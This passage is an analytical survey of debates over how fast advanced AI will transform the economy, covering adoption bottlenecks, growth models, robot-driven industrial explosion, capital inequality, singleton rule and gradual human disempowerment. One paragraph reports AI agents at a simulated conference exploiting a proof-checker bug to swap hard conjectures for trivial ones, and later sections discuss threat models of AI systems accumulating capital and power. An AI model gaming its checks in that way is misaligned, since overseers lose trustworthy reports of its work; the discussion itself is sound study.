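Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each of these bottlenecks as an open question, but they seem least worried about research getting harder. Moore's law required an 18-fold increase in researchers, and training that many people takes years. But a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, though the AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

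The abstraction barrier is harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with no science beyond what was known just before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. If they are right, individual AIs might stay near human level, and new concepts would arrive only as fast as experiments could test them. The thought experiment is a little unfair, though, since no individual human of that period would have arrived at general relativity either.

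Evaluation looks like a more immediate problem. In one case study, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An AI system that improves itself using a faulty test could become very good at passing the test and stop improving at anything else.

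Slow adoption could make the shortage of money worse, though it isn't one of the seven frictions. If customers take ten years to reorganise around AI, AI companies may not earn enough to pay for the next tenfold increase in computing power. Slow adoption could then delay superintelligence as well as its effects. Investors can postpone this problem as long as they expect the revenue to come eventually.

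### Cheap mental work without better AI

Today's AI could change the economy a great deal even if it never became more capable. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization". They expect AI to make the mental work it can already do cheap and standardised, as machines did with many kinds of physical work.

Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. After ten more years at this rate, it would be 10 billion times as large, enough for every AI running today to be replaced by more copies than there are people.

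Spending can't keep growing that fast forever, so they also consider a scenario without that growth, in which better chips and algorithms still make a fixed task at least four times cheaper each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of AI effort that in 2026 found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them.

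Prices might fall more slowly for the work people want most. Attackers and defenders in computer security would each have to keep buying the best models available, and companies might use most of the new computing power for research. Genewein and colleagues think their argument holds even if the estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude.

Making AI cheaper doesn't by itself overcome the barriers to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital that distrusts a sepsis tool won't trust it more because it costs a thousandth as much. But very cheap AI can attempt a task a hundred times and compare the results, which makes it more reliable at work that is easy to check. Industries using the same AI could therefore change at very different speeds.

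### Why AI might spread differently

Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts were cautious about the prediction software of the 2010s, but the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and they often use it without asking their institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

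In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures include much routine work. A medical association's survey found that most doctors used AI, but it included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys behind the 76% and 12% figures probably measured different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a doctor's mind.

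AI may also be easier to adopt than earlier technologies because it can do some of the work of adoption. A lawyer can give it instructions much as they would a paralegal. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, rewrite the training manual and fill in the regulator's forms. People now do much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If AI could do the engineers' job, one of the slowest stages of adoption would go much faster. But AI couldn't accept legal liability for the result or decide for the customer that the system was safe enough.

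Driving provides another argument against fixed limits on the pace of AI progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Alexander and colleagues conclude that self-driving cars took decades largely because AI needs so much more data than people do. Future systems could need less. One that learned from ten examples instead of 10,000 would require far fewer slow trials in the real world.

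Their most important reply is that rapid AI progress does not depend on adoption by most of the economy. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are expert users, face little regulation and can use a new model immediately. They could reach superintelligence while the average office still used AI mainly for emails. They could then use the superintelligence to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

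The diffusion argument is weakest inside an AI company, so this reply is strong. But it requires both runaway self-improvement and a resulting AI that gains power outside the company without going through the slow channels everyone else uses. Alexander and colleagues argue for the first at length elsewhere, but their explanation of the second, which relies on persuaded officials, is fairly thin. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no improvement in an AI's design can remove bottlenecks that lie outside it, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

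Slow adoption also offers little protection against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter in May 2026 that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need to reorganise a company first. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who finds their account of jobs and growth convincing but thinks the risks of AI may justify extraordinary government action (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, because they doubt governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long.

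A gradual start could also be followed by sudden change. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that the slow arrival of AI's effects does not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

### What both sides expected, and late 2026

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* then wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

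"Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. Both expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that AIs shouldn't control critical systems for now, because nobody has solved alignment. They think governments need more expertise, AI companies should be more open, and a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

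Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because the AI would need slow feedback from the real world. They accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were in use within a decade.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that looks likely. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that this well-known programming test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws also support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks measure useful work poorly.

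They all thought AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. It is too early to check, but AI still makes mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and small variations, their average fell to 86%.

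Other predictions have already failed. According to the statement, AI won't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor saw mounting evidence that teams of agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days.

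The writers also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, they were proved wrong after about a year. OpenAI's unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

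Mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, because a computer can check a proof and no one has to manufacture it, buy it or approve it. Rapid progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI's ability has no limit near the human level, but only weak evidence that drug development or house-building will speed up as much.

In the wider economy, adoption has been gradual, as both camps expected. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls AI adoption so normal that it is boring.

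Effects on output are also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These effects come mostly from investing in AI, not from using it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Meanwhile, AI has become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a 2.5% success rate for the best agent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the best earlier models in its comparison. Gallup's figures cover July to September, so they show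 how people used earlier, weaker models.

A calculation shows how such a large improvement can have so little effect at first. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the freelancer does the whole project. With a success rate of 2.5%, using AI wastes time, because the average project takes 10.75 hours. At 21% it takes 8.9 hours, which is hardly worth changing how the firm works. At 41.3% it takes 6.9 hours, so the firm can complete about 1.5 times as many projects. At 90% it would take two hours, including the hour of checking.

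## Why neither steady nor explosive growth can last

People who expect gradual continuation usually assume that the economy will keep growing by a few percent a year, as it has for generations, while those who expect a hard takeoff often assume that it will soon double every few years or faster. Neither pace can last forever, because each would eventually need more matter and energy than anyone could reach. Growth would hit those limits in thousands of years at the slower pace, and perhaps in only decades at the faster one.

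### Why growth used to speed up

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Without its random shocks and some smaller terms, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how much the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The equation is the same as the one for self-improving AI, with r equal to 1.55, so output also reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate for that date is 2047.

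In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a simple explanation for why growth had sped up. More people have more ideas, and once someone has invented a better plough, everyone can copy it. Better ploughs produce more food, which keeps more people alive to have more ideas. As long as most families lived close to subsistence, extra output mostly led to a larger population, so the loop kept getting faster.

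It weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a fairly steady 1.7%. Forecasts based on the older pattern have proved wrong. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth slowed to about 1% a year by 2020.

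Roodman's curve also implies faster recent growth than the economy has had. The simplified formula reaches infinity in 2047 only if output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the average over the previous two decades was under 4%. The ancient figures are also largely guesswork, and other curves fit them. Hanson, for example, described history as a few long eras of steady growth, each much faster than the last. On that account, the economy might double in weeks or even days after the next jump in growth.

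The historical record is weak evidence for any particular date, but better evidence that growth speeds up when output can turn into more minds. Advanced AI would make that possible again. A company with more money could buy more chips and run more AI researchers the same day, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Karnofsky makes this argument in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* with an imaginary "Duplicator" that instantly copies people. Digital people or sufficiently capable AI would have the same effect.

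Roodman also points out that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Standard models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth almost never stays steady. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of the same work, Roodman calls any system that grows faster as it gets bigger "inherently unstable"; such a system could collapse as well as explode.

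### What the growth forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the forecasters have different kinds of AI in mind. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

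*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates like these with much higher ones. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's baseline AGI scenario has growth of 18% a year, and Aschenbrenner expects 30% or more. The high estimates assume that AI replaces human labour and speeds up discovery. The low ones assume slow adoption and consider only recent models, such as GPT-4. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) criticises Acemoglu for in effect assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. That is a fair criticism of Acemoglu's estimate as a forecast for 2034, even if slow adoption makes it look about right for a while.

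Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get both slow and explosive growth from a single model. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that all depend on one another, so output is limited by the "weak links", the tasks that are hardest to improve. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. At 0.5, for example, total output is

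Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

This is Amdahl's law from the previous section, applied to a whole economy. If nine of ten equally important tasks became infinitely productive, output would still rise only tenfold. Once machines can also do the tenth task, the limit disappears.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. He also notes that average US income has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, through electricity, engines, computers and the internet. Perhaps each great invention only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

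The model's history suggests that the number of tasks machines can do matters most for growth. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to work out when tasks were automated, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

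| Forecast | AI's role | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Roughly what 2023 models could do | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, first case | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, second case | Every industry automates like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Korinek and Suh | AGI replaces human labour | 18% a year |
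| Aschenbrenner | AGI leads quickly to superintelligence | 30% a year or more |

Even the explosive case takes more than three decades, because growth speeds up dramatically only when the vast majority of weak links are gone. Someone who accepts this model but expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks within five years would predict a much earlier explosion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines could do the last few tasks, which is partly an engineering question.

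### Robots that build robots

An economy that could manufacture its own workers might grow explosively without any new ideas. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. Today a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gains little, because it has nobody to run the extra machines. If robots could do almost all skilled physical work, factories could build the robots, chips and power plants needed for more factories.

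They offer two rough calculations. In the first, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories are doing so. Their number then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. In the second, a robot costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year, so even with $25,000 in running costs it pays for itself in under six months.

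MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that output could double every few years or even months, and eventually perhaps every few days or weeks. They base the last figure on fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, and can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. This is good evidence that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but much weaker evidence that steelworks could. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that new factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission.

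Binder's estimate has a firmer basis. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and of the equipment each one uses. Binder uses these to work out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly once a year. If people consumed half of it, doubling would take 20 months.

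*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* tests several possible obstacles to growth. Making robots and computing power ten times as expensive slows growth only moderately, and poorer metal ores hardly matter. Oil is more of a problem, since building up four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use most of the remaining oil. An economy running on solar or nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows for faster construction and better-chosen production methods, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months.

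These are speed limits for an economy already designed to grow as fast as possible. Today's economy has many restaurants and few robot factories, so growth would start more slowly. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A reader of the first part argued that advanced chip factories might delay the whole expansion because they are complex and take a long time to build. The author was sceptical but hadn't investigated this in detail.

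Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow tenfold in less than four years. Beyond some point, growth that fast would have to serve a purpose other than ordinary consumption, such as an arms race or settling space.

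Governments might also choose to adopt AI more slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain. Binder doubts that every country would hold back, since any country that allowed robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

### Work that people want people to do

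Some jobs may remain human because customers prefer people to do them. Jones mentions music and sport, and Binder mentions babysitting. As machines make everything else cheaper, this work takes up a growing share of spending, an effect economists call cost disease. If it makes up a tenth of the economy today, the amount of it never grows, and the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is 0.5, total output as people value it could never exceed ten times today's level, however many robots there were.

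This objection is strong against explosive growth in GDP but weak against an industrial explosion, because making steel doesn't depend on services such as babysitting. GDP could grow by 3% in a year when the number of robots doubled. Binder forecasts physical output for this reason, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, while Jones and Tonetti model income, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Physical output is the better measure for some purposes. For example, a country with a hundred times as many drone factories as its neighbour is far more powerful, even if both spend most of their money on services such as live music.

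The factories themselves would slow down if they still needed people for some tasks, such as a repair that no robot could do. Binder replies that people who had lost other jobs could do the repairs. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then AI would probably be able to do that task too. This argument works for jobs that most people can learn, but not for a safety approval that only a few officials may sign.

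### Eight thousand years of 2% growth

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that a world economy growing by 2% a year would double every 35 years and, after 8,200 years, be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

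Faster growth reaches the same point much sooner.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | 10 times today's output | A billion times | 3 × 10^70 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 1,050 years | 8,200 years |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 14 years | 125 years | 980 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 9 years | 79 years | 620 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 30 years | 234 years |

Energy would run out earlier. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year and matches the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. The limit would come even sooner, since most of those stars are too far away to reach by then. Expanding further into space couldn't sustain the growth either, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, that volume would grow at most a thousandfold, while 2% annual growth would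 multiply the economy by about 10^77.

Today's growth is therefore temporary, whichever view is right. Karnofsky expects it to end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. Unless long periods of decline also occur, only about 80 more centuries can grow this fast, so ours will be among the fastest-growing in history.

Some readers replied that they would start worrying in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers by imagining an observer billions of years old, for whom growth at the current rate has only just begun. This shows how unusual the present is, but it gives no reason to expect the change by 2060. Another 500 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 20,000 times as large, an extraordinary increase but still far below the limit set by the number of atoms available. "Gradual continuation" is therefore a claim about decades or centuries.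 Narayanan and Kapoor claim no more than that, and they decline to describe even 2045.

Karnofsky argues that the long record of acceleration makes an explosion more natural to expect than another 10,000 years of 2% growth. But growth could also stay near 2% for two centuries and then gradually fade, which is equally consistent with the arithmetic.

### Could value grow without matter?

People already pay for songs, software and advice that use very little material, so perhaps the economy could keep growing as people make ever better things from the same atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible in theory and then tests how far it could go.

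Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A "perfect year" made up of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times annual world output. (Karnofsky uses 3 × 10^8, ten times the number of seconds in a year, but the error changes the result by little more than a century.) Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy could be a person having a perfect year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would be worth that much after about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be worth 20 billion times as much as a perfect year.

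Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove value has a limit. It does show that continued growth would require beings whose experiences were nothing like ours, so it wouldn't be continuation in any ordinary sense. The objection is much stronger over a few centuries. If people increasingly wanted better medicine and better stories instead of more steel, 2% growth could continue long after energy use reached its limit.

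### How high the plateau is

Explosive growth also has to flatten, and much sooner than steady growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that AI progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit.

The level where growth stops matters as much as its speed, as with an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that level could be very high. Human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's use. Solar farms in space that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, could supply more than a billion times today's use. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in seven years and a billionfold in thirty. At 2% a year, the same increases would take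 about 230 and 1,050 years.

But growth might stop far below those levels, perhaps because people had enough or because voters refused to let factories cover the deserts. If output doubled every year from 2035 and levelled off at ten times its starting point, the explosion would be over before 2039. The world of 2060 would be much richer than today's, but with almost no growth, a government could help one group only by taking something from another.

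## Scarcity, property and political power afterwards

Energy and matter will still be finite whether growth stops at ten times today's output or at a billion times, and someone, not necessarily a human, will have to decide who gets them. This is true after either a hard takeoff or centuries of slow change.

### What stays scarce

AI can make things cheap if they are scarce only because they take work to make, but land and status are scarce for other reasons. If a bay has room for a thousand houses and everyone becomes a hundred times richer, the houses will cost about a hundred times as much, and a thousand families will still live there. Greater wealth can't increase the total amount of status either, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth.

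Energy and matter would take much longer to run short. Nesov's LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies, or one for every two people alive today. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. A few ambitious minds would still be enough to make galaxies scarce, because a mind that runs on a computer could use almost any amount of matter to think more, live longer or copy itself.

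### Capital when labour no longer matters

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L argues against the claim, which people sometimes make, that money won't matter after AGI. Capital here means machines, data centres and software, as well as the money that pays for them.

Talent is currently hard to buy. Outsiders can't easily tell who is good, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. If an AI were as good as the best engineer, anyone with enough chips could run as many copies as they liked. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose their main way of earning it. Christiano adds in *Machine intelligence and capital*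 that owners can control machines, land and ideas more fully than an employer can control a worker.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates the argument in terms of investment. In its scenario, nobody can get ahead by working or founding a company, and everyone has equally good AI financial advisers, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. If they grow a thousandfold, a person who started with $10,000 has $10 million, but a person who started with $10 million has $10 billion and can still outbid the first for a house on the bay.

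In practice, some investors might earn higher returns than others. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that ordinary American savers couldn't put their pensions directly into the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. If private investments earned 30% a year and public ones 20%, then of two fortunes that started equal, the one invested privately would be 11 times as large after 30 years. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell concludes that unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been, only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

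Extreme inequality needn't mean poverty. L Rudolf L estimates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In the best case, L Rudolf L expects something like a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil. People would live well, but hardly anyone could change their position in society or have much effect on the wider world.

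### Competition between many powers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also considers a "multipolar" world, in which no single agent takes over. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Wages then fall to roughly the cost of running the substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Capital earns all the income, so people who own some become very rich and the rest depend on charity or redistribution.

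The economist Tyler Cowen thinks instead that smart machines will always make some people more valuable. A doctor whose diagnoses come from a machine can still be a therapist, a friend and a coach, and rich clients will pay well for that. Cowen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. That guarantees some trade, but the wages may be too low to live on. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, nobody will pay that person more than 50 cents for it unless they specifically want a human.

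Population growth could then use up any surplus. Suppose a million digital minds share a fixed income equally, and one of them makes a copy of itself every year, as do all its copies. After 20 years the copies make up half the population, and everyone's share has halved. After 30 years they outnumber the other minds by about a thousand to one, and everyone gets about a thousandth of the original share. Requiring parents to support their offspring from their own resources could protect the other minds, because only the lines that kept copying would become poor.

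Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to space. He imagines a time a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and everyone has access to it. Colonists spread by sending out "seeds", craft that build an industrial base at a new star and then launch more seeds. A colony that spends a few centuries on art before launching falls behind one that doesn't. Eventually, the only colonists left at the leading edge are those who spend almost nothing on luxuries. They have the best possible technology, but their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals, or of people in the past who lived near subsistence. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such lives.

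The prediction covers only the frontier, and it depends on a long list of assumptions. For example, defending a settled star must take far fewer resources than conquering it, and there must be no aliens in the way. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants.

They also require that nobody can control the frontier. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, people there can send later, better ships to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, the fastest colonists are out of reach. A government that wanted a gentler frontier would therefore have to act before then, and make sure every colony kept to the rules afterwards.

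### Would superintelligence make economics obsolete?

One objection is that all this applies human economics to a world where it no longer makes sense. If a superintelligence can make nearly anything, perhaps nobody will need prices, and ownership may mean nothing to it.

Prices could disappear if a single AI planned everything, but L Rudolf L expects them to continue if many actors trade, even if humans never see them. A single planner would still have to make choices, because matter used in a telescope can't also be used in a garden. Nesov agrees that goods and services would be a poor measure of a superintelligence's wealth, but thinks the supply of matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would still limit what it could do.

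The objection is much stronger against property. Shares are worth something only if somebody will enforce the owner's rights. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, questions the assumption that humans would go on owning the capital, or controlling the future at all. If AIs can replace all human labour and multiply without limit, the distribution of wealth among humans may be the wrong thing to worry about.

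People could lose their position even if nobody broke the law. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares human owners to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital and spend a fifth of what it earns, while AI-run companies that in effect own themselves have the other 1% and reinvest everything. If capital earns 100% a year, the AI companies will own half of all capital after about 44 years. A law against AI ownership would prevent this if someone could enforce it. Human ownership would therefore depend on politics, and human politics could end in several ways.

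### Rule by a single power

A singleton could emerge from a small lead if progress is fast enough. With a three-month lead, a country's AI would be about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every year, 8 times if it doubled every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubled every week. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes control.

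A singleton would end war and diplomacy between rival states. It wouldn't necessarily end elections, since a world government could hold them. But unlike past rulers, a ruler with loyal machines wouldn't need soldiers and police officers who were willing to obey, so nobody could force that ruler to accept losing an election.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that nobody could impose their will on everyone without a sudden takeover by one AI, which he has long thought unlikely. MacAskill would answer that a coalition of countries could also gain control. But a coalition that gains power slowly gives its rivals time to copy its AI, sabotage its data centres or threaten nuclear war. The case for expecting a single power to rule the world is therefore much weaker without a hard takeoff. Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in about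 a billion years. That may be a good reason not to call such rule permanent, but the ruler could still deny people a vote until then.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose political power without anyone seizing it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why many introduced mass schooling and wider political rights. Even dictators depend on police officers who may refuse orders to shoot.

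If AI can do all these jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals has to worry about its neighbours. Each replacement makes sense by itself, and no AI has to seek power for this to happen. But once institutions can do without people, they get nothing in return for looking after them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Those citizens tend to have less say in how the state is run.

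Culture could change in the same way. In the past, a belief system that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs could keep spreading it, that limit would no longer apply.

People might remain rich while their influence over the economy and the state steadily shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

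#### When labour's share falls from 60% to 5%

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Suppose a country starts with that share and a total income of 100, and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then makes the economy five times as large, while labour's share falls to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 |
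| Wages | 60 | 25 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 475 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 7.5 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 95 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 69% | 7% |

Wages have fallen by more than half, although the country is five times as rich. The economy would have had to grow 12-fold to keep total wages where they were. The government has nearly four times as much revenue and hardly depends on workers for it. If they all refused to pay tax, it would lose 7% of its revenue, compared with more than two-thirds before.

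Strikes also become weaker. A general strike used to stop most production, but after transformative AI, machines can do most of the strikers' work. Jobs that the law reserves for humans could be an exception. If every shipment legally required a human signature, signing would pay badly because so many people could do it, but a strike by all the signers would stop trade. The government could remove that power by repealing the law.

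Votes, on the other hand, are worth more than ever as long as they still affect policy. If voters raise the tax on capital to 40%, revenue rises to 197.5. The same public services as before cost 26, so the government has 171.5 left to hand out, nearly three times the old wage bill. Most people would be much better off than when they worked. Owners might move their capital abroad to avoid the tax, which is why Trammell wants a global one.

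Households would then depend for most of their income on a decision that the government could reverse. If a later government halved the payments to regions that voted against it, those regions would have little leverage except their votes, and the government would have a strong reason to make sure those votes didn't count. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because using the state to fix the economy leaves people more dependent on the state.

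Norway shows that a country can have large oil revenues and remain democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so the institutions in place before the money arrives may matter a great deal. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work, pay tax and serve in its army, so it is only a partial test.

#### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions keep one another in check, so that governments, for example, would restrain companies that harmed the public. They reply that companies can also influence governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money.

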